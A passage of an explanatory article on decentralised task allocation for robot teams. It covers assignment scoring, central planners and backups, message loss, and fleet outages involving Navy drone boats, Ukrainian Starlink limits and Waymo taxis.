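# Task allocation without a central planner: decentralised teams, failures and limited communication

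## What is task allocation, and what does peer-to-peer communication rule out?

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which task and, when a member takes on several, in what order. The members, called agents, may be software or machines, such as drones carrying medicine to people cut off by a flood, carts in a warehouse, or rovers surveying a site. One computer can gather all the agents' information and decide for all of them, or the agents can decide among themselves by exchanging messages. How well either arrangement works depends a good deal on who can communicate with whom.

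### Scores and assignments

Any method of allocation needs a number for how well a given agent would do a given task. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define it as the quality the robot expects to deliver minus the cost it expects to incur. A robot that would do a job with quality 20 at cost 10 scores the same as one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5. If the robot cannot do the task, or the cost outweighs the quality, the score is zero. These scores are estimates, made inexact by sensor noise, and they include only the factors the designer chose. If the score ignores battery charge, the highest-scoring allocation may strand a robot.

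Take three robots, A, B and C, and three tasks, with these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Robot B | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Robot C | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Each robot can do one task. The three robots can be matched to the three tasks in six ways, with total scores of 23, 19, 19, 17, 17 and 11. The best assignment gives task 2 to A, task 1 to B and task 3 to C, for 9 + 9 + 5 = 23. Two of the three robots do not get the task they are best at. A scores one point less on task 2 than it would on task 1, but B scores at least five points more on task 1 than it would on either of the others.

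In general form this is an integer programme, meaning an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Write sᵢⱼ for the score of agent i on task j, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if agent i gets task j and 0 if it does not. Then:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task j,

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every agent i,

and xᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 1}.

The top line adds up the scores of the pairs that the plan uses. The next line limits each task to at most one agent, which makes the allocation conflict-free, and the line after it limits each agent to at most one task. In the example, x is 1 for the pairs A2, B1 and C3 and 0 for the other six. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the accounts that minimise cost instead. In that version every task has to go to some agent, because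 otherwise assigning no tasks would have the lowest cost.

Listing all the pairings quickly becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Ten robots and ten tasks can be paired in 3.6 million ways, and twenty of each in more than two billion billion. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the exact optimum without listing them all, in a time that grows no faster than m × n² for m robots and n tasks. Gerkey and Matarić ran it on a 700 MHz Pentium III, which was slow even for 2004, and solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and problems with 300 robots in under a second.

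This version of the problem is tractable because an algorithm can search for task prices instead of searching through the pairings. Suppose task 1 costs 4 points, task 2 costs 2 and task 3 is free. After paying, A would keep 6, 7 or 2 points from tasks 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so A does best with task 2. B does best with task 1 and C with task 3, each keeping 5. The robots can therefore never keep more than 7 + 5 + 5 = 17 points between them. Every full assignment includes all three tasks, so the prices always add up to 6, and no assignment can be worth more than 23. Giving each robot its best task reaches that total, because no two robots pick the same one. Prices like these exist for every problem of this kind.

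### From single tasks to routes

Most teams have more tasks than robots, so each robot needs a schedule. Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems along three dimensions. Robots can do either one task at a time (ST, single-task) or several (MT, multi-task). Tasks either need one robot each (SR, single-robot) or may need more (MR, multi-robot). The assignment either covers only the present moment (IA, instantaneous assignment) or covers future tasks too (TA, time-extended assignment). The single-task classes cover most practical problems, because most robots can only be in one place at a time and robots that do several tasks at once are uncommon.

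| Class | In plain terms | Equivalent problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | One task per robot, one robot per task | Optimal assignment | Exact solution in polynomial time |
| ST-SR-TA | Each robot gets a sequence of tasks | Scheduling on parallel machines | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | Some tasks need several robots together | Dividing a set into groups | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | Groups and schedules at once | Multiprocessor scheduling | NP-hard |

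No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a strongly NP-hard problem, this is true even when all the numbers involved are small.

The jump between the top two rows matters most for what follows. In the assignment problem each pair has a fixed score, but on a route a stop's score depends on the stop before it, so there is no longer a table of scores to work from. The number of possible plans does not explain the jump, because it is enormous in both rows. Gerkey and Matarić had assumed independent tasks, and Korsah, Stentz and Dias later extended the scheme to interrelated ones in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (2013). In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) study a typical case, in which robots on a grid must between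 them visit a set of known places. They class it as ST-SR-TA with dependencies inside each robot's schedule. Their standard set-up of four robots and ten places already allows about a billion different plans.

Planning routes also requires choosing what to minimise. Let Lᵢ be the length of robot i's route from its starting point through its stops in order. MinSum minimises the total length of all routes, Σᵢ Lᵢ, while MinMax minimises the length of the longest route, maxᵢ Lᵢ. Suppose one robot stands at the start of a corridor and another 14 metres along it, with places to visit at 4 and 8 metres. If the robot at the start visits both, the total and the longest route are both 8 metres. If each robot visits the place nearer to it, the total rises to 10 metres but the longest route falls to 6. The first plan, which leaves one robot idle, is therefore better under MinSum, and the second is better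 under MinMax.

If all robots move at the same speed, MinMax is a proxy for the team's finishing time, while MinSum is closer to a measure of fuel use or wear. Much of the standard routing software comes from logistics and minimises the sum. *HEHA* (2025), a paper on teams exploring unknown terrain, warns that this can leave the exploration waiting on one robot with a long route. A comparison between two allocation methods therefore means little unless we know which goal the experimenters measured. Choosing a different goal doesn't make the problem easier, since minimising the longest schedule is also strongly NP-hard.

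### A planner, an auctioneer, or neither

A central planner is one computer that gathers information from all agents, computes the allocation and sends out orders. It may be in a ground station or on one of the robots. With the full score table, it finds the 23-point plan immediately. Any planner has to approximate when a routing problem is large, but a central planner does so with all the information in one place.

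In the usual form of auction, one team member still decides who does each task, although people often describe auctions as decentralised. This member, the auctioneer, announces a task, and the others bid their estimates of how much they would add by doing it. The auctioneer then awards the task to the highest bidder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that all the bids have to reach the auctioneer, so the method needs a network that connects every bidder to it. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) accordingly places markets in the middle of a spectrum that runs from a single planning agent to robots relying on local knowledge alone. In some of the systems it surveys, the robots themselves auction the tasks they discover, so the role of auctioneer can move around the team, though each auction still has a single auctioneer.

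In decentralised allocation, every agent decides for itself and no particular agent is indispensable. Gerkey and Matarić describe a simple example from robot soccer. Each player broadcasts its scores for the available roles, and then every player runs the same assignment algorithm on the same table of scores. As long as they break ties by the same rule, they all reach the same assignment without anyone in charge.

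That scheme works only if the robots plan from identical data. Suppose that in the example A's scores never reach C, and C plans as if the team were only B and C. The best plan for those two gives task 1 to B and task 2 to C, for 15 points. A, working from the complete table, also goes to task 2. Nobody does task 3, and the team scores at most 18 of the possible 23 points, even though every robot calculated correctly. Decentralised methods differ mainly in how they prevent or repair such disagreements. Many use some form of consensus, a procedure by which agents reach the same value by repeatedly exchanging messages with their neighbours. Auctions without an auctioneer, covered later, are one such method.

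Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, note that control engineers often use "decentralised" only for agents that do not communicate at all, and "distributed" for those that do. Their survey uses "decentralised" for both because, in their view, what matters is where the decision is made. The broader usage suits task allocation better, since nearly every method of interest involves messages.

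### What the short links take away

Peer-to-peer communication means that messages pass directly between agents in reach of each other, without a base station, server or satellite link. The lack of a base station is an argument against a central planner outside the team, but one of the agents can still do the planning. Suppose the three robots form a line in which A can talk to B and B can talk to C, but A and C are out of each other's reach. A and C can send B their scores, and B can solve the problem and send each of them an order. This takes four messages. B could also pass on the scores themselves, still using four messages in total, so that all three robots had the whole table. The messages would be longer, but A and C could then carry on without B. Gerkey and Matarić thought central assignment was probably the better choice for teams of fewer than about 200, provided that the robots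 can broadcast their scores.

Losing the global view undermines the central planner. Gerkey and Matarić call an allocation optimal if nobody could do better using all the information in the system combined. With short-range links, often no single member has all that information. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) models drones that deliver supplies after a disaster, with a radio range of 250 metres in a much larger area. It defines the ideal allocation as the one a controller with full knowledge would compute, but treats this as unattainable in practice. Each drone keeps its own information about the mission, which can be out of date, especially about distant drones and tasks. A robot may fill some of the gaps without radio by seeing a teammate already at work on a task, but only at close range.

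Peer-to-peer communication also rules out guaranteed delivery. A sender can ask for an acknowledgement, but the acknowledgement can get lost too, and then the sender does not know whether the message arrived. In task allocation, the messages that cause problems when lost are claims ("task 2 is mine") and reports of completion. In Lott and Honary's simulations, a robot removes a place from its list when it reaches the place or hears that a teammate is there. If the report is lost, the robot makes an unnecessary trip.

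### The communication graph

The communication graph shows which agents can exchange messages with each other at a given moment. It has a point for each agent and a line for each working link. In the example, the graph is A–B–C. A graph's diameter is the number of hops on the shortest route between the two agents that are furthest apart. It is 2 in the example and would be 9 in a line of ten robots. If agents exchange messages in rounds, each passing on what it has heard, the diameter is the number of rounds needed for news from every agent to reach all the others.

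The graph changes as the robots move. Liu and Zhang link two drones only while they are within range of each other. If A, B and C are in a row, 200 metres apart, and the range is 250 metres, the graph is the line above. If B then flies 60 metres towards C, it loses its link to A. Carrying out a plan can therefore break the network the team used to agree on it. Information can still reach everyone if the graph is not connected at every instant, though. If A and B can talk only in even minutes, and B and C only in odd ones, a message from A still reaches C through B, but more slowly. The guarantees of many decentralised methods require only that the links that appear over some bounded period together connect the whole team.

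Links that exist can still fail in several ways. Under independent random loss, each message is lost with a fixed probability, whatever happened to the one before. If that probability is 20 per cent per hop, a message from A reaches C through B 64 per cent of the time. Repeating messages works well against this kind of loss, since the chance of losing five copies in a row on one link is about 1 in 3,000. But real radio loss often comes in bursts, and repetition then helps much less. Lott and Honary simulate bursts with a link that switches between a good and a bad state and tends to stay in its current state. With their settings and the same 20 per cent average loss, a lost message is followed by another lost one 84 per cent of the time, and the chance of losing five in a row is about 1 in 10. They also model loss that grows with distance, so that the robots farthest apart receive the fewest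 messages from each other.

Short delays cause less trouble. Lott and Honary use about 0.04 seconds per message, against 1.6 seconds for a robot to move one square, so a message arrives before the situation has changed much. Delay becomes serious when a message has to wait for two robots to meet, because the claim or score it carries may be out of date by then.

A network is split when its communication graph has broken into groups with no link between them, which Liu and Zhang call "information islands". Messages cannot pass between the groups, even if resent, until a robot moves or a link recovers. In the line A–B–C, losing B or either link splits the network. If A stops hearing from B, it cannot tell whether B has broken down, flown out of range or merely has poor radio reception. A's best task is task 2 if B is still working on task 1, and task 1 if B is gone.

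## How does a central planner fail, and can backups save it?

A central planner gathers reports, computes an allocation and sends out orders, then repeats the cycle when something changes. In a typical arrangement, described in *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024), a central station runs a planner and a monitor. The planner uses the list of pending tasks and each robot's position and battery level, while the monitor receives reports of failures and delays. If a robot fails but the current plan still meets all its requirements, the monitor leaves the plan alone. Otherwise, the planner computes a new plan from scratch for the remaining tasks and robots. In *RobotFleet* (2025), an open-source framework for central planning, a robot tries a task up to three times and can request a new plan over a connection to the planner that stays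 open.

The whole cycle needs a working planner, and every step except the computing also needs working links.

### What breaks at each step

In *Communication Constrained Task Allocation with Optimized Local Task Swaps*, Liu, Michael and Shell call any controller that a team relies on for its assignments a single point of failure, meaning a component whose loss stops the whole system. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney likewise warn that the whole team stops if a leader robot breaks down or loses communications.

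Whether the team stops depends on when it loses the planner. In the running example, if the planner is on robot A and A fails before sending any orders, B and C wait for instructions that never come, and the team scores 0. Had B and C bargained with each other instead, B would have taken task 1 and C task 2, for 15 points. The full team could have earned 23 points, but the 8 from A's own work would have been lost under any arrangement, so the loss from putting the planner on A is the other 15.

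If A fails just after sending its orders, B still does task 1 and C still does task 3, for 9 + 5 = 14 points. B and C could have scored 15, but C receives no message that task 2, which is worth more to it, is now free.

A team therefore stops when it runs out of orders, which may be long after it has lost its planner. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) deliberately gives its robots orders they can follow after the planner fails. The robots share a charging station, and a central node must approve each new trajectory before a robot follows it. If no answer arrives by a deadline, each robot uses its last approved trajectory, which leads to the charger, and its stored place in the queue. The robot at the front leaves at once, and the others idle until their turns come. The paper proves that even when the central node has failed,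 no two robots need the charger at the same time and none runs out of energy on the way. The fallback doesn't assign the robots any new work.

A working central planner cannot help a robot it cannot reach. Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication*, note that central methods suffer when the network drops messages between the master and an agent, though they add that decentralised methods also get worse on bad links. Bapat, Bora and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication*, attribute poor communication to jamming, long distances, faulty hardware, and missions on which robots stay silent because transmitting would reveal their position. Even excellent links to its neighbours don't help a cut-off robot unless they relay its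 messages, because the planner makes the decisions.

Messages that do arrive may be out of date. Suppose B reports its scores and then runs into an obstacle, so that its score for task 1 falls from 9 to 3. A, still working from the old table, sends out the plan that was optimal for the old scores. That plan now earns 9 + 3 + 5 = 17 points. With the new score, A should have taken task 1 itself and given task 2 to B, for 10 + 4 + 5 = 19. Liu and colleagues argue that optimality no longer matters when the situation changes faster than the planner's inputs.

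Orders can also arrive late. Congestion around the planner is a more serious cause than radio delay, which is seldom to blame on its own. With Lott and Honary's settings, a report and an order that each cross four hops take about a third of a second, much less than a robot needs to move one square. In a line of ten robots with the planner at one end, the reports need 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 transmissions if relays pass them on one by one, and the orders need another 45. The link next to the planner carries 18 of these 90 transmissions, and the link at the far end carries 2. Moving the planner to the fifth robot cuts the total to 50 and the load on the busiest link to 10, but one machine must still handle every report and order. Liu and colleagues point out that an overloaded controller slows down the entire team.

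### The odds of a round trip

Suppose that each hop delivers a message with probability q, whatever happens on the other hops. A robot that is h hops from the planner needs h successful deliveries for its report and another h for its order. The chance that both arrive is

q^(2h).

With q = 0.9 and h = 4, this is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. More than half of the round trips therefore fail, even though each hop delivers nine messages in ten.

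Relays can resend lost messages. If each sender tries up to three times, a hop fails only when all three copies are lost, which happens with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance of completing a round trip with four hops each way rises to 0.999⁸, about 99 per cent.

| Hops to the planner | One try per hop | Up to three tries per hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 66% | 99.6% |
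| 4 | 43% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 19% | 98.4% |

Retrying adds few transmissions, because a sender that stops as soon as it receives an acknowledgement needs 1.11 tries per hop on average, or slightly more if some acknowledgements are lost. Retries matter more because the planner usually needs to hear from every robot. If ten robots are each four hops away along separate routes, all ten round trips succeed about once in 5,000 attempts with one try per hop, and 92 per cent of the time with up to three. Random loss by itself is therefore a weak argument against central planning. Decentralised teams face the same problem whenever information has to cross the whole network.

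Retries help less when losses come in bursts. At an average loss of 20 per cent, three tries per hop raise the success rate of a four-hop round trip from 17 to 94 per cent if the losses are independent. In the bursts that Lott and Honary simulate, three copies sent in quick succession all fail about 14 per cent of the time, so the round trip succeeds only about 30 per cent of the time. The sender can space out its copies so that some are sent after the burst, but then the order arrives later.

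Resending a message during an outage achieves nothing until the outage ends. Sustained jamming is nearly as bad. Bapat and colleagues study teams in which well under one message in a hundred gets through. Even at one in a hundred, a sender would need about 460 copies for a 99 per cent chance of getting a message across a single hop, and a robot that keeps quiet to stay hidden can't send that many.

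### Six auctions with one auctioneer

The formula treats a round trip as either a success or a failure. In practice, much depends on what a central method does after a message is lost. An auctioneer is a useful example because every bid and award passes through it. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, compared six auctions, each with a single auctioneer, as its links to the bidders got worse.

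In the Parallel Auction, the auctioneer offers all the tasks at once and the robots bid on each separately. The Sequential Auction offers one task at a time, so a robot can consider what it has already won when it bids. In the Combinatorial Auction, robots bid on sets of tasks, which matters only when the value of a set differs from the total value of its separate tasks. G-Prim generalises Prim Allocation, an older method that extends a branching network from the robots' positions, one stop at a time. The other two, the Repeated Parallel Auction and Repeated G-Prim, spread the bidding over several rounds. Otte and colleagues also tried versions in which the auctioneer announces the earlier winners again in later rounds.

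The auctions ran in simulation, with links ranging from perfect to non-existent, and on real quadrotors (four-rotor drones). In some trials the robots' values for the tasks were random numbers, and in others the costs were travel distances. The goals included highest total profit, MinSum and MinMax. The distance-based trials used both independent message losses (the Bernoulli model) and bursts of losses (the Gilbert–Elliott model).

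With perfect communication, many of the auctions performed about equally well. As the links became less reliable, their results diverged, and the best auction depended on how reliable the links were. G-Prim and its repeated version held up relatively well when communication was poor. Re-announcing earlier winners was an easy way to improve the multi-round auctions. A designer who picks an auction by its results on a perfect network may therefore pick the wrong one for the field. A poor result for one central auction on bad links is also not enough to show that central auctions in general do badly on them.

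The auction's rule for missing acknowledgements shows how a central method can degrade without collapsing. The auctioneer is also a robot that can do tasks, and it does a task itself when the winner doesn't acknowledge the award. If the award arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost, two robots do the same task. If each message is sent once and arrives independently with probability q, this happens to a share q(1 − q) of the awards, which is 9 per cent when q is 0.9 and peaks at 25 per cent when q is 0.5. The share falls to zero when the links fail completely, because no award arrives and the auctioneer does everything alone. That would take a long time, but as long as the auctioneer survives, lost messages leave no task undone.

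### Standby planners and elected leaders

Bapat and colleagues note that agents under a central planner need to communicate only with the centre, whereas decentralised agents often repeat one another's calculations. The obvious way to keep these advantages of central planning when the planner fails is to have a backup planner.

In the running example, B can be the standby. It relays C's scores to A, so it already has the information it needs. If A fails before sending its orders, B solves the problem for two robots, takes task 1 and gives task 2 to C. The team then earns 15 points, the same as with bargaining. If A fails after sending the orders, B can move C from task 3 to task 2, which raises the total from 14 to 15. In this example, a working standby removes the whole disadvantage of the central design.

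A team with more than one possible standby needs a rule for choosing among them. *MATE-BT* (2026), a framework for teams of different kinds of robots, ranks the robots able to lead by a preset priority and breaks ties by identity number. Each robot keeps its own list of the teammates that appear to be present and acts as leader if it is the highest-ranked candidate on that list. Robots with identical lists therefore pick the same leader without a vote. When the leader has been silent for too long, the next in rank takes over. The new leader starts the mission plan from its first phase and checks each phase against the current state of the world, so it does not need its predecessor's records.

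The standby cannot distinguish a failed planner from a bad link, because in both cases the signals stop arriving. Its designers must therefore choose how long it waits before taking over. Suppose the planner sends one signal a second and the standby takes over after missing five in a row. If 20 per cent of signals are lost independently, a false alarm occurs about once an hour, but if losses are as bursty as in Lott and Honary's simulations, one occurs about once a minute. Waiting for twenty missed signals reduces this to about four an hour, but leaves the team without a planner for twenty seconds after a real failure. Robots that already have orders for the next few minutes may be unaffected by the gap, which is another reason to send orders well ahead.

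A false alarm does harm because it can leave the team with two planners. *MATE-BT* accepts this risk. If the network splits, each group may have its own leader until the groups reconnect and their lists agree again. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) describes a stricter handover for CADRE, a NASA technology demonstration with a team of lunar rovers. Every agent carries a copy of the planner, but only the elected leader's copy is active. When a new leader is elected, the old leader's planner stops committing tasks and becomes inactive at once. Each agent's controller drops the tasks it has not started, finishes those it has started, and only then reports to the new leader that it is ready for work.

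These rules prevent an agent from serving two planners at once, but the new planner has to wait for any controller that is in the middle of a long task or out of radio range. In the example, if C had already set off for task 3 when A failed, it would finish that task and the team would stay at 14 points. The rules also assume that the old leader learns of the change, since otherwise it would keep acting as leader.

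### Planners that vote

Voting solves the problem of a leader that keeps acting as leader after it has lost its position. Several computers, called replicas, each keep a copy of the same list of decisions. One of them acts as leader and proposes an entry, such as "task 2 goes to A". The decision takes effect and the order goes out only when more than half of the replicas have stored the entry. The best-known protocols of this kind are Paxos, which Leslie Lamport devised, and Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014.

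Voting works because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. With replicas on A, B and C, for example, the majorities {A, B} and {B, C} share B. A new leader needs votes from a majority before it can act, so at least one of its voters holds every decision that has already taken effect, and the protocol ensures that the new leader keeps those decisions. An old leader that is still active can't get a conflicting order approved, because it would also need a majority, and at least one member of that majority has voted for the new leader and rejects the old leader's proposals.

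Suppose three replicas fail independently and each is up 95 per cent of the time. All three are up 0.95³ = 85.7 per cent of the time, and exactly two are up 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 13.5 per cent of the time, so a majority is working 99.3 per cent of the time. A single planner with the same reliability is down for one hour in 20, and the group of three for about one hour in 140. With five replicas, of which any three suffice, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. Four replicas do worse than three, at 98.6 per cent, because a majority of four is three, so the group can still tolerate only one failure but has one more machine that can fail.

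Plain standbys would keep a planner available even more of the time. At least one of three machines is up 99.99 per cent of the time, and under a standby scheme that machine would carry on alone. Under voting, it has to stop, because it can't detect whether the other two have failed or are merely out of reach and still giving orders. Voting therefore makes a planner available slightly less often, but ensures that two are never in charge at once.

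Voting also adds messages, because the leader has to hear back from at least one of the other two replicas before each decision. If both are one hop away and each message is sent only once, with a probability q = 0.9 of arriving, at least one replica answers 96 per cent of the time, so voting adds little delay when the replicas are close together.

### What backups cannot fix

Replicas that are close together tend to fail together. The figure of 99.3 per cent assumes that replicas fail independently, but three computers in one ground station share a power supply, and three on neighbouring robots share the weather and any nearby jammer. Replicas that run the same program on the same list of decisions can also crash together on the same bug. Suppose each replica is still up 95 per cent of the time, but one of the five percentage points of downtime comes from a cause that stops all three. A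 working majority then exists only 98.5 per cent of the time, so the group is down twice as much as it would be if failures were independent. Adding more replicas cannot raise availability above 99 per cent, because the shared cause would stop them too.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that a small fixed number of central controllers has the same drawbacks as a single one. The arithmetic shows they are wrong about independent crashes, but their argument is stronger for the other failures in the cycle. Replicas in the ground station don't help a robot that can't reach the ground station. Because the replicas all work from the same reports, they will all vote for a plan based on a stale score. And since every decision still goes through one leader at a time, adding replicas doesn't reduce the load on that leader.

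Spreading the replicas among the robots reduces the shared risks but exposes the group to network splits. During a split, no system of replicas can be both consistent and available. Eric Brewer conjectured this limit in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. It is called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency means that the replicas behave as if there were only one copy of the data. Availability means that every working replica answers every request. Partition tolerance means that the system still meets its guarantees when the network has split.

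Suppose the network has split into two groups, with a replica in each. A robot in one group asks for task 2, and its replica grants the request. A robot in the other group then asks for task 2. No message can cross between the groups, so the second replica has the same information as it would if nobody had claimed the task. If it grants the request, both robots have the task and the replicas are no longer consistent. If it refuses, or waits for the link to return, it is no longer available. A better protocol can't help, because the information the replica needs is in the other group.

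Voting protocols preserve consistency when the network splits. The side with a majority of the replicas carries on, and the other side can't safely commit to anything new, however many robots it has. If two of three replicas are in the ground station and the third is with nine drones in the field, a split between them leaves the ground station able to make decisions but with no drones to command, and the drones get no new orders. Putting the replicas on the drones would keep the field team working as long as it stayed together. If the team broke into three groups with one replica each, no group could decide anything.

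The minority can still carry out the orders it already has, since the theorem limits only new decisions. The approved trajectories and fixed queue for the charging station therefore remain safe when the central node stops responding, because the robots settled the one important conflict before they lost contact. This method works for conflicts that a designer can foresee, but it can't allocate a task that turns up during the split.

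The theorem applies equally to teams without a central planner, whose robots keep their own lists of who does what. They too have to choose between waiting and risking a conflict. So does a team with elected leaders, which in *MATE-BT* keeps working in separate groups and sorts out the differences afterwards. The better choice depends on how much harm a conflict would do. If two drones check the same flooded house, the team has wasted a trip, and making one of them wait for permission could easily waste more. But the team may lose both drones if they descend to the same landing pad at the same moment.

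## What has happened when real fleets lost their communications?

A fleet may stop when its link fails because it has no backup link, because its vehicles can't carry on alone, or because they can't divide tasks among themselves. Decentralised allocation solves only the last problem, so an outage is evidence for it only if the vehicles could still move, could still reach each other, and had tasks that needed reallocating.

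### Boats adrift off California

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing two dozen uncrewed boats off the California coast when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, went down worldwide. The operators lost contact, and the boats drifted for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes the episode using internal Navy documents, which also show that Starlink problems disrupted other boat tests.

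Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so it can lose many and still work. But spare satellites give no protection against a fault in something they all depend on, and the same is true of backup planners that share a program. In July 2025, another outage cut off users worldwide for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed internal software that runs the core of the network.

The most direct fix for the boats would have been a link that doesn't pass through SpaceX, such as another satellite service or a radio on shore. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Jeans that the department uses several resilient systems, but none of them kept the operators in touch with these boats.

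More autonomy on board would also have helped, if each boat had carried orders for the next hour and permission to follow them. The boats may have lacked only the permission. A test boat that has lost its human supervisor is usually safer stopped than under way, so a designer might well program it to stop.

The boats could probably have reached one another by radio without a satellite, since two antennas three metres above the water are in line of sight up to about 12 kilometres apart. But they would have needed to divide the tasks again only if something had changed during the hour, such as a boat breaking down. Peer-to-peer allocation would also have done little because the boats were not allowed to move.

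### A satellite service with a speed limit

Ukraine's trouble with Starlink began on 14 October 2026, when terminals on fast-moving drones started losing their connections because of a speed limit. Ukrainian forces use Starshield, the military version of the service. According to *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, terminals had previously stayed connected at close to 470 kilometres an hour. The limit fell to 60 overnight and rose to 161 that evening. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) gives the opposite order, with a limit of 160 first and a lower one the next day.

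The early reports were confused. UNITED24 Media explains that a terminal lost its connection two or three minutes after exceeding the speed limit, so different units reported different cut-off speeds. To pilots, the deliberate limit also looked much like a faulty radio.

On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister said that connections were stable above 400 kilometres an hour, according to Blann and Morton (2026) in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*. By 12 November Ukrainian officials were describing renewed limits, Euronews reported in *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Two soldiers confirmed the limits to Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, while President Zelenskyy said that SpaceX denied any restriction and cited a technical issue. Zelenskyy was still complaining of the limits on 24 November, according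 to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

Responsibility for the limits is also disputed. *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, states that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, denied imposing the limits and said that the use of Starshield was up to the US government. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the uncrewed technologies department of a Ukrainian charity, suspected political pressure but told Militarnyi that a software fault was possible.

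Lyukov also said that ordinary terminals in the area lose their connection above about 70 kilometres an hour, and that special accounts lift this limit for Ukrainian forces. At least three units reported losing contact at 75 kilometres an hour, as would be expected if the exemption had stopped working. The later limit of about 160 kilometres an hour fits that explanation less well. Nothing suggests that the satellites or terminals had broken, and a second Starshield terminal on each drone would have been subject to the same limit.

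Paying for Starlink didn't give Ukraine or its allies control over it. Militarnyi cites a report that Germany funds the contract, which runs until April 2027. An independent backup would need a different owner as well as different hardware, and governments are now looking for one. In *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*, Krištopaitytė (2026) describes a Canadian satellite network backed by a contract worth 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. Altman (2026) warns in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* that every alternative has massive drawbacks. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that by 1 December Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own systems.

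These are mostly searches for a second link, which is the right thing to look for because the drones have human pilots, who send their commands over the satellite connection. Even if the drones could agree on who does what, they would still have nobody flying them. They could relay a pilot's commands from one to the next without a satellite, but a central decision-maker would still be directing them. Better onboard autonomy would reduce the need for a pilot, but the drones would still need a link wherever commanders want a person to approve the important decisions.

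### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco, which at one point affected 130,000 customers, put out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo attributes this to something other than the fleet losing contact with its controller, although that is what it looked like.

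Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses, which a human gives, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

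Remote assistance therefore played a central part, and there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 assistants each need half a minute per request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car to ask waits 15 minutes. Any help desk behaves this way when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. On a normal day, a small staff can look after a large fleet because one car's difficulty has little to do with another's, but the power cut caused the same problem at hundreds of junctions at the same time.

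As the blackout went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. This central order could work only because many of the cars could still receive it. Waymo then began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. With that information on board, a car can make more decisions itself and has less need to request help when traffic lights are out.

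Better allocation might have eased one problem. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and according to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, somebody may have to free particular cars before others can move. A system that treats each car as an independent case is badly suited to this. The cars could agree on the order by short-range radio, or a dispatcher who sees the whole street could decide it. With the links working, this would have been easier for the dispatcher than for the cars.

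An earthquake could be harder to handle, because it might bring down the mobile network along with the traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle one. A car waits longer for an answer when there are too few assistants, but it gets no answer if the network fails, so it must then at least be able to get out of the way by itself.

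### Where radio doesn't reach

Boats and taxis can usually carry a second radio, but a second radio often fails underground and under water for the same reason as the first.

Sea water conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives currents in it and quickly loses its energy. The wave's strength falls to 37 per cent of its starting value over a distance called the skin depth, which in a good conductor is

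δ = 1/√(πfμσ),

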